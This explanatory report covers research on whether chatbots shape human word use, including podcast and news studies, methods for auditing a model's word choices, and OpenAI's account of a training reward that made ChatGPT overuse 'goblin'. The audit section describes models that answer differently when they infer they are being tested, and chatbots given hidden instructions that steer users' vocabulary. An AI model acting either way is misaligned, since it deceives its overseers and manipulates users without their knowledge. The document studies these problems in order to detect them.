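The researchers transcribed every episode with the same software. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to a system that wrote fillers down. A change-point test on those transcripts would have flagged "um" even if nobody had changed how they spoke. The researchers also had a language model check what the high-scoring words meant in context, since a raw count of "swift" includes mentions of Taylor Swift and the SWIFT banking network.

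### Building a counterfactual from other words

A synthetic control estimates a word's counterfactual frequency, which is how often the word would have been used without the suspected cause. The estimate is a weighted average of the frequencies of "donor" words that the cause should not have affected. The analyst chooses weights that make this average follow the target word's frequency as closely as possible before the cause appeared. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to one. The average with those same weights is then the estimate for the period after the cause appeared.

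The figures in this invented example are the number of articles containing each term per 1,000 articles in a city's local press. An operator changes its chatbot's instructions at the end of 2022.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "traffic fee" | 10 | 12 | 14 | 21 |
| "orchard" | 8 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| "plumber" | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Half "orchard", half "plumber" | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

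The mixture matches "traffic fee" exactly until 2022 and predicts 15 for 2024. The observed figure of 21 is 40% higher.

"Traffic tax" would make a poor donor, although it may seem a more natural comparison than "orchard", because the chatbot could also change how often people use it. Suppose each term appears in 100 articles and the chatbot leads 20 writers to switch from "tax" to "fee". "Fee" rises to 120 and "tax" falls to 80, so "fee" is 50% above its donor although it grew by only 20%. If the chatbot instead made people use both terms more, the donor would rise too and hide the effect.

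For this reason, Yakura and colleagues excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to each target word. They also restricted the donors to words with GPT scores near zero. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose frequency had changed most like the target's over the six years before ChatGPT's release. The fitting procedure gave most of these no weight. The words "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars" account for 82% of the synthetic control for "delve". They have little to do with delving, but their combined frequency had closely tracked that of "delve".

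In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The researchers repeated the comparison for other kinds of podcast and for the last six months of data.

| Podcasts | December 2023 to May 2024 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
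| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample of all topics | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

Only the rise in science and technology is clear. The business result is borderline and the education result just misses significance. The sample of all topics shows no reliable rise, so the study doesn't establish that English speakers in general took up "delve". The sports interval is wide enough to include a substantial rise, a substantial fall or no change.

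The later fall below baseline is also uncertain. In science and technology the interval includes zero. Only the all-topics sample shows a fall of borderline significance (*p* = 0.05), and use of the word had not clearly risen there earlier. People may have started avoiding a word they had never overused, but the synthetic control may also have become less accurate, since the period used to match it had ended three years before.

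### Placebo words

Any word will drift from its synthetic control to some extent. To measure how much, Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the 100 donor words as if ChatGPT had favoured it. They divided each word's average squared error after the release by its average squared error before, so that a word would not stand out just because its control matched it poorly from the start.

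The *p*-value is (*r* + 1)/101, where *r* is the number of placebo words with a ratio at least as high as the target's. The squared error for "delve" had roughly quadrupled, and no placebo word had a ratio that high. The *p*-value for "delve" is therefore 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 placebos. The researchers got the same *p*-value when they applied the method to 360,445 academic talks on YouTube.

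### Many words and many dates

A single word could have become more common for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so Yakura and colleagues built a synthetic control for each of 3,535 word stems. They measured the gap between each word and its control in base-10 logarithms, then fitted a segmented regression to the gap's yearly movement, with the knot at ChatGPT's release. The change in slope, β₂, measures how much faster the word moves relative to its control after the release. The fit ends 18 months after the release, when GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 in the free version of ChatGPT.

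Of the 36 words in the top 1% of GPT scores, 28 sped up and 8 slowed down. The statistical model estimated the direction with confidence for 13 of the 28 and 2 of the 8. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" rose and stayed up, while "underscore" fell despite having one of the highest GPT scores.

The average β₂ was +0.030 for words with the top 1% of scores, +0.025 for the top 2%, +0.015 for the top 5% and +0.013 for the top 10%, compared with +0.004 for all words. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the words, the average for the top 1% rarely exceeded +0.013. The increase in β₂ among higher-scoring words is stronger evidence of AI influence than the rise of "delve" alone, since a general change in how people talk on podcasts would not obviously favour the words that OpenAI's models add to scientific abstracts.

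The average effect is fairly small, however. A slope of +0.030 amounts to about 7% extra growth a year, or 11% over 18 months. The researchers report a median peak among these words of about 50% above the control, but a peak is the highest point of a fluctuating series, so it overstates the typical difference. They found no matching decline among the words that ChatGPT disfavours, so speakers seem to have picked up some of the words it favours without dropping those it disfavours.

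To test the timing, the researchers moved the knot one month at a time. For the 28 dates whose 18-month windows closed before ChatGPT's release, the average slope of the top 36 words was nearly flat, at +0.0004. It was +0.033 at the release and peaked at +0.042 in September 2023. The *p*-value, 0.034, is the lowest possible with 28 dates, but their windows overlap, so they are not independent tests. The late peak is plausible if people needed time to pick up the words, but it also means the test can't tie the change to November 2022 rather than the following months.

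The researchers also looked for the strongest shifts regardless of GPT score. The four steepest falls were in "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus", while "GPU" and "Python" were among the rises. These changes were as easy to detect statistically as the rise of "delve", and only the independent measure of the models' preferences distinguishes them from it.

### Exposure to AI-written text

The differences between kinds of podcast fit the idea that exposure matters, since people who discuss science and technology probably see more AI-written text than people who discuss sports. But Yakura and colleagues did not measure how much anyone used ChatGPT or read its output.

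Studies of scientific writing have found similar gradients. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) reports marked changes in style among Chinese, Japanese and Korean author groups, smaller ones among Indian and Italian groups, and minimal or inconsistent ones among German and French groups. The changes tend to be larger for authors whose languages are further from English, who may find chatbots more useful. Thelwall and Kousha compared journals from one publisher, MDPI, and found that the share of articles containing an AI-associated term rose between 2021 and 2025 by an average of 2 percentage points in *Universe* and 12 in *Information*. Interpreting these gradients also depends on guesses about who uses chatbots, and in written work the gradients may reflect pasted text.

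Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, suggest testing this more directly by following individual speakers over several years, recording how much AI-generated language they encounter, and seeing whose vocabulary changes. Such a study would be expensive, and heavy users of AI might differ from light users in other ways.

### An experiment with planted synonyms

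Random assignment avoids that problem. Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 496 people played a guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Each participant saw six pictures and had to work out which one the chatbot was describing. For some participants, hidden instructions made the chatbot use one word from each of nine pairs, such as "cup" and "mug" or "fix" and "repair". For the others, it used the other word from each pair. After each of 12 rounds, participants described the correct picture aloud.

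Participants used a word in 61% of cases if the chatbot had used it, and in 17% if the chatbot had used its synonym. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. After that, they described new pictures for an imagined future human player, with no chatbot present, and the figures were 58% and 23%. Finally, they saw both words beside a picture and chose the one they preferred, picking the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

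The experiment shows that a hidden instruction to a chatbot can change the words people say aloud a few minutes later. Only 15 participants (3%) noticed the chatbot's choice of words. Because the words were assigned to participants at random, the result can't be due to the chatbot following an existing trend.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about contested words. The researchers deliberately chose familiar pairs with no strong difference in formality, and a person loses nothing by saying "mug". Someone who opposes a city's traffic charge has a reason to keep calling it a "tax", and may notice when a chatbot keeps saying "fee". The exposure was also unusually concentrated. Each word appeared in four of the 12 rounds, and the researchers instructed the chatbot never to repeat a participant's synonym, whereas ordinary chatbots often pick up the user's term. The game also gave players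 a reason to adopt a shared vocabulary. The researchers took the last measurement in the same session, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

### The Florida State podcast study

Anderson and colleagues at Florida State University studied unscripted speech. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, taking equal numbers of each show's episodes from before and after 2022. They compared 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI with 87 synonyms.

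The AI-associated words rose by a weighted average of 0.210 on a logarithmic scale where zero means no change (*p* < 0.001). The synonyms averaged 0.033, which did not differ significantly from zero, and about as many fell as rose. This agrees with the larger study's finding that the change is concentrated in words that models favour.

The individual words are less consistent. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "realm" fell by 18% and "crucial" by 25%, and all four changes were significant. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the larger study's 44%, but this was not significant because the word remained so rare, rising from roughly 30 occurrences to 50 (2.9 to 4.3 per million). "Align" rose by 37%, and the researchers suspect this reflects growing discussion of aligning AI systems with human values.

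Taking equal numbers of episodes did not quite keep the mix of shows constant, because episodes vary in length. The *Lex Fridman* podcast supplied about 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards, which would inflate the later frequency of any word its host or guests favour.

Unlike a synthetic control, the synonyms do not show how use of the AI-associated words would have changed without ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues point out that many of these words were becoming more common before 2022, so ChatGPT may have amplified their rise, or they may have spread without it. The researchers say they have no counterfactual and leave the cause open. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* reports that Tom Juzek, who supervised the project, also stressed how hard it is to prove that AI is responsible.

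### Putting a probability on AI's role

Thelwall and Kousha give a figure for each word that looks like a direct answer. They searched 1.25 million full articles for 80 terms and calculated the probability that a language model wrote a given term in a 2025 article:

*p*(LLM | term) = (*p*₂₀₂₅ − *p*₂₀₂₁) / *p*₂₀₂₅

Here *p*₂₀₂₁ and *p*₂₀₂₅ are the shares of articles containing the term in those years. "Underscoring" went from 0.4% to 17.2%, which gives 0.98. The value is 0.78 for "delve" and 0.51 for "crucial".

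Thelwall and Kousha state that the formula assumes language models caused the entire increase. It therefore can't be evidence that they did. The formula divides a word's excess over its 2021 frequency by its current frequency, so it would give a high probability to any word that rose quickly for any reason. "GPU" could get one because more people were writing about machine learning hardware. For words that fell, the formula gives negative numbers, such as −0.97 for "moreover", which cannot be probabilities.

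The result also depends on the final year. "Delve" appeared in 4.9% of articles in 2024 but only 2.1% in 2025, so ending the comparison in 2024 would raise its figure from 0.78 to 0.90. Thirty of the 80 terms became less common in 2025. If the assumption holds, the figures help show which words are the best signs of AI-written text. "Crucial" was already in 30% of articles in 2021, so finding it in a paper is weak evidence that AI wrote it.

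### Do rival words lose ground?

If "delve" were replacing "examine", "examine" would become less common as "delve" became more common. Galpin and colleagues tested this idea in biomedical abstracts from PubMed by comparing the 2020 and 2024 frequencies of 32 words associated with AI and up to five synonyms of each.

In most cases the synonyms also rose. Use of the verb "underscore" grew by 766%, "emphasize" by 181% and "highlight" by 79%, while "stress" fell by only 3%. "Significant", "substantial", "notable" and "noteworthy" all rose, although "important" fell by 23%. The researchers conclude that authors or their chatbots are adding emphasis more often, not just choosing a different word for it.

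One step in the method may exaggerate this pattern. A thesaurus gave too many synonyms, so Galpin and colleagues asked a version of ChatGPT which ones were most relevant to academic abstracts. It may have picked words it tends to use itself, which would be the most likely to become more common. The researchers also note that language models' role in causing the changes is still an assumption, though a plausible one.

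The finding supports the decision to keep synonyms out of a synthetic control, since including "emphasize" would have hidden much of the rise in "underscore". For the same reason, an analyst who tracked "underscore" only as a share of all such verbs would understate its growth. The share is still useful for "traffic fee" and "traffic tax", because a campaign for one name would be expected to displace the other.

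### Other explanations for the podcast result

The causal claim depends heavily on the donor words, which are combined to form the synthetic control. "Dose" makes up 20% of the control for "delve", and talk of vaccines declined after 2022. If "dose" declined too, the control would have fallen and "delve" would seem to have risen more than it did. But even if "dose" had halved, the control would have dropped by only 10–13%, too little to explain the 44% gap between "delve" and its control.

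Yakura and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing and weighting donors. The *p*-value for "delve" rose from 0.01 to 0.05 without the filters for meaning and GPT score, and to 0.04 with a different weighting of the same donors. With only ten donors it was 0.09, the lowest value possible with ten placebo words. The result therefore doesn't depend on one set of donors, but it looks less decisive in these versions. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT may also have affected every word slightly. The total effect would then be unknown, because the comparison would measure only how much more the favoured words changed than the neutral ones.

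Publicity is another possible cause. By mid-2024, "delve" was becoming known as a sign of AI writing, and an episode whose hosts joke about the word still counts as containing it. The check on word senses may not remove such mentions. But publicity about "delve" can't easily explain the rise of words less well-known as signs of AI writing, and leaving "delve" out lowers the average slope of the top 1% only from +0.030 to +0.027.

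Publicity is a better explanation for the later fall in "delve", because speakers may have begun to avoid the word. However, ChatGPT's free version switched in the same months from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, which uses "delve" less, so the fall might also reflect less exposure to the word. Neither explanation easily accounts for "boast" and "meticulous", which remained elevated even though GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the signature words. Speakers may have adopted these two words into their ordinary vocabulary, or something other than ChatGPT may have increased their use.

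Discussion of AI also boomed in the months after ChatGPT's release. If science podcasts began to invite more academics, formal words such as "delve" and "intricacies" could have become more frequent together without anyone changing how they spoke. Donor words matched only on past frequency might not capture such a change. Removing the ten shows that used "delve" most made almost no difference, which rules out a few hosts as the cause but not a general change of guests. Florida State's fixed set of shows only partly solves this problem, because guests can also change within a show. Following the same speakers through the period would be a better test.

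Changes in the use of contested terms are even harder to trace to AI systems. Few events would make people say "delve", but a council vote or new road signs could make them say "traffic fee". Neither event would affect the use of "orchard" or "plumber", so the analyst would need a comparison group that gets the same news but isn't influenced by the chatbot, such as outlets in the same city whose staff don't use it. With a single term, the analyst also couldn't use the gradient across 36 favoured words and would have to rely on differences in exposure to the chatbot, which none of these studies measured directly.

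## How can a model's own word choices be audited?

A lexical-bias audit is a controlled test that measures a model's word preferences against a stated reference. An analyst asks a chatbot the same question a thousand times, then changes one word and asks again, with the two versions mixed in random order. Because the order is random, a consistent difference between the answers must come from the changed word. News coverage can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun a year of local news without an event such as a council vote. An audit can establish that a chatbot favours "traffic fee", but not that anyone has started using the term.

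### The choice of reference

Suppose a chatbot chooses "traffic fee" over "traffic tax" in 90% of its answers to neutral questions. The size of its bias depends on what that 90% is compared with, as these invented figures show.

| Reference | Share of "fee" | Gap | Meaning of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local articles written by people | 50% | 40 points | The chatbot favours "fee" more than local journalists do |
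| The same model before preference training | 60% | 30 points | Later training added most of the preference |
| Last year's version | 89% | 1 point | The latest update changed almost nothing |
| Rival chatbots | 85% | 5 points | Most of the preference is common to the industry |

The human text used for comparison has to come from the same kind of task as the model's text, because a news report and a chatbot's advice would differ in vocabulary even if a person wrote both. The analyst must also decide whose writing to compare against, since council documents may always use "fee" where residents' letters mostly use "tax".

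Comparing a model with its version from before preference training helps to locate the source of a habit, but companies rarely release that version of a commercial model. It is also hard to test, because base models, which have learned only to continue text, often ramble or ignore the question. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* found a milder political skew in six base models than in 20 finished chatbots, but such responses could hide part of the base models' skew. Developers can also compare the outputs that training rewarded with those it did not.

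Comparing a model's answers with those of an earlier version can reveal a sudden change in word choice, provided someone saved the earlier answers before the company withdrew that version. A comparison with rival models can reveal habits peculiar to one company, but it will miss any that the models share.

None of these references defines neutral wording. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged that political bias has no agreed definition or measure. An audit should therefore report how far a model's wording differs from a named reference, such as "40 points above local journalists", instead of just calling it "biased".

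### From prompts to a list of favoured words

An audit that searches for favoured words has six steps:

1. Write many prompts that raise the topic without using either contested term, and set some of them aside.
2. Put each prompt to the model several times, in random order and in a new conversation each time. Record the model version, settings and date.
3. Count every term in the answers and in the reference text.
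4. Calculate how strongly each term separates the two, allowing for chance.
5. Correct for the number of terms tested.
6. Test the surviving terms again on the prompts set aside.

The fourth step is hard because simple comparisons of word frequency can single out uninformative words. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared how Democrats and Republicans spoke about abortion in the US Senate. When they subtracted one party's relative frequencies from the other's, the top Democratic word was "to" and the top Republican word was "the", since very common words produce large differences by chance. Rare words, in turn, produce large ratios by chance. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times a Democrat's, but for "April" they were 7.4 times.

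Their solution starts with the log-odds ratio and adds a prior, which is an expectation about each word's frequency before the comparison. For a model (*m*) and human text (*h*), the estimate is

δ = ln[(*y*ₘ + α) / (*n*ₘ + α₀ − *y*ₘ − α)] − ln[(*y*ₕ + α) / (*n*ₕ + α₀ − *y*ₕ − α)]

where *y* is the term's count and *n* the total number of words. The prior acts like α₀ extra words of ordinary text on each side, of which α are the term in question. A rare term with few real occurrences stays close to "no difference", while a term with many occurrences hardly moves. The analyst then divides δ by its approximate standard error:

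*z* = δ / √(1/(*y*ₘ + α) + 1/(*y*ₕ + α))

In a hypothetical audit, the model's answers and the matched human articles each contain 100,000 words. The prior has the weight of 50,000 words, and its word frequencies come from a large archive of local news.

| Term | Model | Human | Prior α | Odds ratio with prior | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 6,000 | 5,880 | 3,000 | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| "traffic fee" | 90 | 40 | 25 | 1.77 | 3.7 |
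| "gridlock" | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

"The" has the largest difference in counts and "gridlock" has an infinite ratio before the prior is added, but "traffic fee" has by far the highest *z*. The prior reduces the odds ratio for "traffic fee" from about 2.25 to 1.77. A larger prior would reduce it further, so the analyst should choose the prior before seeing the results.

A *z* of 3.7 is convincing if the analyst named "traffic fee" in advance. If the term came from a search of 5,000, chance alone would produce about one score that extreme, and the Bonferroni correction would require a *z* of about 4.4. The analyst can settle the matter by retesting the promising terms on the reserved prompts. With 20 such terms, the required *z* falls to about 3.0. If "traffic fee" then scores 84 against 42 in a new pair of samples, its *z* is 3.1 and it passes.

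Clustering inflates these scores too, since twenty answers to one prompt tend to be similar. If clustering doubled the standard error, the first *z* would fall to 1.8. It is therefore better to use many prompts than to repeat a few many times, and to resample whole prompts instead of single words.

Published audits set these details differently. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) compared models' feedback on the same essays when the prompt described the student as failing or exceeding academic standards. It built its prior from both sets of feedback combined and kept words with at least 30 occurrences and a *z*-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. A cut-off this lenient is better for finding candidate words than for confirming them. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) based its prior on 10,000 prompts that users had written to chatbots, which reasonably represent ordinary requests but are less suited to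 representing ordinary answers.

### Finishing the same sentences in 34 languages

An audit can also have a model continue existing text instead of answering questions. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) sampled up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release. He split each sentence near the middle, had a model continue the first half, and compared the result with the journalist's second half. Because both versions follow the same opening words, differences in topic affect the comparison much less than they would with unrelated texts.

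The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper variant of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Juzek counted how many continuations contained each word within a window of 12 tokens, added one half to every count to avoid dividing by zero, and ranked words by the logarithm of the ratio of model frequency to human frequency. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 16 human continuations and 5,180 of the model's, a ratio of 314 after the adjustment.

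"Additionally" ranked even higher, with no human uses and 421 by the model. Its ratio of 843 results from adding 0.5 to each count, and adding 1 would have given 422. Dividing the log of each ratio by its standard error, as Monroe and colleagues recommend, reverses the order, with a *z* of about 23 for "emphasize" and about 5 for "additionally".

The absence of "additionally" from the human halves may result from the design. The word occurs about 15 times per million words in the full news collection, so the human halves, with about 1.2 million words, should contain roughly 18 uses. But writers often put it at the start of a sentence, and the human halves contain only the second half of each sentence. The model could finish one sentence and begin another. "Emphasize" does not have this problem, since its 16 human uses are close to the 22 expected.

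The rankings were otherwise stable. Rankings from new random samples had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. Rankings from earlier OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, had correlations of 0.86 to 0.96 with the original. The earlier models matter because GPT-4.1 came out in 2025, too late to have influenced the news that Juzek went on to study.

The lists for many languages contained words with similar meanings. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18. Juzek found these matches by translating and reading the lists. With 200 words per list, some matches would occur by chance.

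Juzek therefore also ran a test with embeddings, which represent meanings as lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how close two words are in meaning. The 20 most overused English words had an average similarity of 0.730 to their nearest counterparts on the other lists, compared with 0.668 for random English words of the same grammatical types (*p* = 0.006). Embeddings are a crude measure, since "emphasize" and its Dutch translation "beklemtonen" scored only 0.47, but the result suggests that the overlap is real. His possible explanations include training common to all languages and feedback mostly from English.

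Juzek then tracked the 20 words the model most overused in each language through published news from 2020–2021 to 2023–2024. Their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%, with increases in 26 languages and decreases in eight. Comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, fell by an average of 4.5%. In English, "emphasize" rose by only 43%, although the model used it 314 times as often as people did.

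Individual languages varied widely around these averages, from +89% in Romanian to −33% in Persian. All 34 changes were statistically significant, including the falls, but with so many words nearly any difference would be. The mix of news sources also varied from year to year, and the collection lacks the information needed to correct for that. Using the top 50 words instead of the top 20 lowers the average rise to 9.9%. The results are consistent with AI influence on news writing, but they cannot separate pasted AI text from changes in journalists' own vocabulary, and some of the words were already slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT.

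### Two names for the same thing

Audits of contested vocabulary start from known disputes, because random news sentences would seldom lead a model to mention a topic such as a city's traffic charge. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* counted partisan terms from Congress, 1,000 for each party, in chatbots' policy recommendations and comments on public figures. All 20 chatbots used language closer to the Democrats'. When applied to 48 news outlets, the same count agreed well with independent ratings of their political leanings (a correlation of 0.80).

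However, many of the terms name different subjects, so a chatbot that writes about "gun violence" instead of a "balanced budget" has made a choice of topic rather than wording. The lists may also work less well outside Congress. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) found that partisan patterns learned from congressional speech transferred poorly to television.

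Comparing two names for the same thing controls for topic. American politicians call one tax either the "estate tax" or the "death tax", and Monroe and colleagues describe "death tax" as a famous example of a party coordinating its wording. The audit counts how often the model uses each name and calculates each one's share of the total. For the traffic charge, some prompts would describe what drivers pay without naming it, and others would use one of the two names.

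Suppose the chatbot says "fee" in 90% of answers when the user uses neither word, 98% when the user says "fee" and 40% when the user says "tax". The chatbot tends to echo the user, but it replaces "tax" in 40% of answers and "fee" in only 2%. This difference would be worth investigating even if the chatbot's default to "fee" had an innocent explanation, such as the council's official terminology.

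*Framing the Narrative* applied the part of this design that varies the user's words. It tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using matched questions that differed only in terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term moved the model's stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. The paired terms were not always exact synonyms, so part of the effect may come from differences in what they imply.

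The same study varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education across 2,700 invented profiles. Stating an ideology shifted the model's answers most, moving them towards that ideology. These tests scored political stance and did not count which names the model chose, but they show that results from an audit with one kind of user cannot be assumed to hold for all users.

Audits across languages have a similar problem. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) covered disputes over islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, and others that Japanese call Senkaku and Chinese call Diaoyu. A question in Japanese that names the islands already uses one side's term. To measure the model's own preference, an analyst would have to describe the islands by their location and see which name the model uses.

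*Poli-Bias* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 5,600 pairs of prompts about legally equivalent actions in international conflicts, varying the country involved. Every model treated countries in tension or active conflict less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. Part of this difference comes from refusals and rejected premises, which a count of loaded words alone would miss.

### The laboratories' own tests

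*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five versions each, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. One question is about the Mexican border's role in security, and its charged conservative version says the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, another OpenAI model, scored answers from 0 to 1 for five faults, including language that amplifies the user's slant and quotation marks that belittle the user's phrasing.

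OpenAI reported little bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones, especially liberal ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than earlier models'. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher.

Anthropic states that Claude should use neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones where possible, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had written this into Claude's system prompt. This is an open example of an operator instructing a chatbot on vocabulary. Anthropic's own test for even-handedness compares answers to paired requests from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The score covers refusals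 and engagement with opposing views, so a high score does not show that the model's terms are neutral.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* tests rhetoric more broadly. It used GPT-5.5 to compare answers about matched left-wing and right-wing subjects, using a list of 38 techniques. In May 2026, commercial models scored between 25% and 47% for consistent rhetoric. The score combines word choice with emphasis, caveats and other techniques, so it does not measure vocabulary alone.

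All three tests rely on a language model as judge. A judge can recognise sarcasm or a slanted implication that no word list contains, but it may share the habits of the model under test. If both models treat "traffic fee" as the ordinary name, the judge will not mark it down. Judges also disagree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as judge gave noticeably different results for Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted answers that were polite but did not do what the user had asked. Counting "fee" and "tax" is a narrower test, but anyone with the saved answers can repeat it.

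### What an audit can miss

An operator could tell a chatbot to prefer "traffic fee" only for users in the city, only in the month before a vote, or only when someone asks how to vote. An audit run from another country in a different month would find nothing, however many times it repeated its prompts. Varying location, date and user profile helps, but nobody can test every combination, so a clean result applies only to the conditions tested.

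Many audits also use a company's programming interface, which lets software send prompts directly to a model, while most people use an app. The app may add a system prompt, memories of earlier conversations and web results. In Juzek's checks, removing his short, politically neutral system prompt lowered the rank correlation between word lists to 0.90 in English and Spanish and 0.83 in Czech, while drawing a different sample of sentences left it at about 0.99. A hidden instruction about vocabulary could have a much larger effect, and if it existed only in the app, an audit through the interface would miss it. OpenAI's test leaves out behaviour tied to web search, where the words of retrieved pages could affect the answer.

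The test itself may also affect a model's answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tests six leading models on three standard political questionnaires and argues that the scores partly reflect who the model infers is asking. A model that recognises a questionnaire could answer more carefully than it does for residents. Prompts from real conversations, used with the users' consent, would be harder to recognise as a test. An analyst could also compare the chatbot's choice between "fee" and "tax" in a formal questionnaire with its choice when helping a user write to the council.

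## What did word statistics show in cases whose cause is known?

An audit can show that a chatbot favours a word, but usually not why. In a few cases, the company running the model has explained the cause. Outside researchers have tested several possible causes in another case, the overuse of "delve". An analyst can use these cases to compare how accidental and deliberate changes appear in word counts.

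### OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often, typically in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit to an unintended effect of training. The company's account relies on records that outsiders cannot inspect. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* repeat OpenAI's figures, so they don't independently confirm them.

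The investigation began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's output had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no absolute frequencies, so "goblin" could have gone from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses or from 400 to 1,100.

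A larger rise followed with GPT-5.4 a few months later. This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by "personality", a setting that lets users choose the chatbot's tone. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a word the model picked up from a general internet trend would have been spread more evenly across personalities. The published parts of the Nerdy system prompt include an instruction to use playful language but don't mention creatures.

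The prompt could explain some of the whimsy, but not why the word "goblin" became more common from one release to the next. OpenAI therefore suspected reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a higher score, called the reward. The investigators compared answers from this training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

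Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in topic, but OpenAI does not say how many datasets it audited or how large the difference in scores was. The smallest number of datasets that can yield 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. A fair coin tossed 21 times would land heads at least 16 times about 1% of the time. This would be fairly strong evidence that the reward favoured the creatures if the investigators had chosen that reward in advance, but it is somewhat weaker because they singled it out after seeing that it stood out.

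The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if mentions tripled from 300 to 900 per million with the prompt, they would also roughly triple from 4 to 12 per million without it. OpenAI attributes this to later training that used the model's own answers as examples to imitate, which taught it the habit again. A search of such examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

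OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures dropped. They rose again with GPT-5.5, even though it never had that personality, because its training had started before anyone found the cause. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant.

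Counts of ordinary output were enough to find the rise, its concentration in one personality and its return. An outsider could also have found the concentration by asking each personality the same questions, but would have needed a large sample. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the habit appeared in traffic from LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. But about an hour of simple one-question tests produced no mentions of goblins in ordinary answers.

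Only OpenAI could examine the reward scores and the training examples. Without them, the concentration of goblin mentions in the Nerdy personality would be equally consistent with a deliberate cause, such as an undisclosed instruction in its prompt to mention goblins.

### "Delve" and its relatives

No company has published comparable records for "delve", so outside researchers have had to work without them. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, first compiled a list of words whose increased use needed explaining. They calculated how much each word's relative frequency in PubMed's biomedical abstracts had changed between 2020 and early 2024, and found that about 7,300 words had increased significantly. Starting from the largest percentage increases, they discarded words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 without one.

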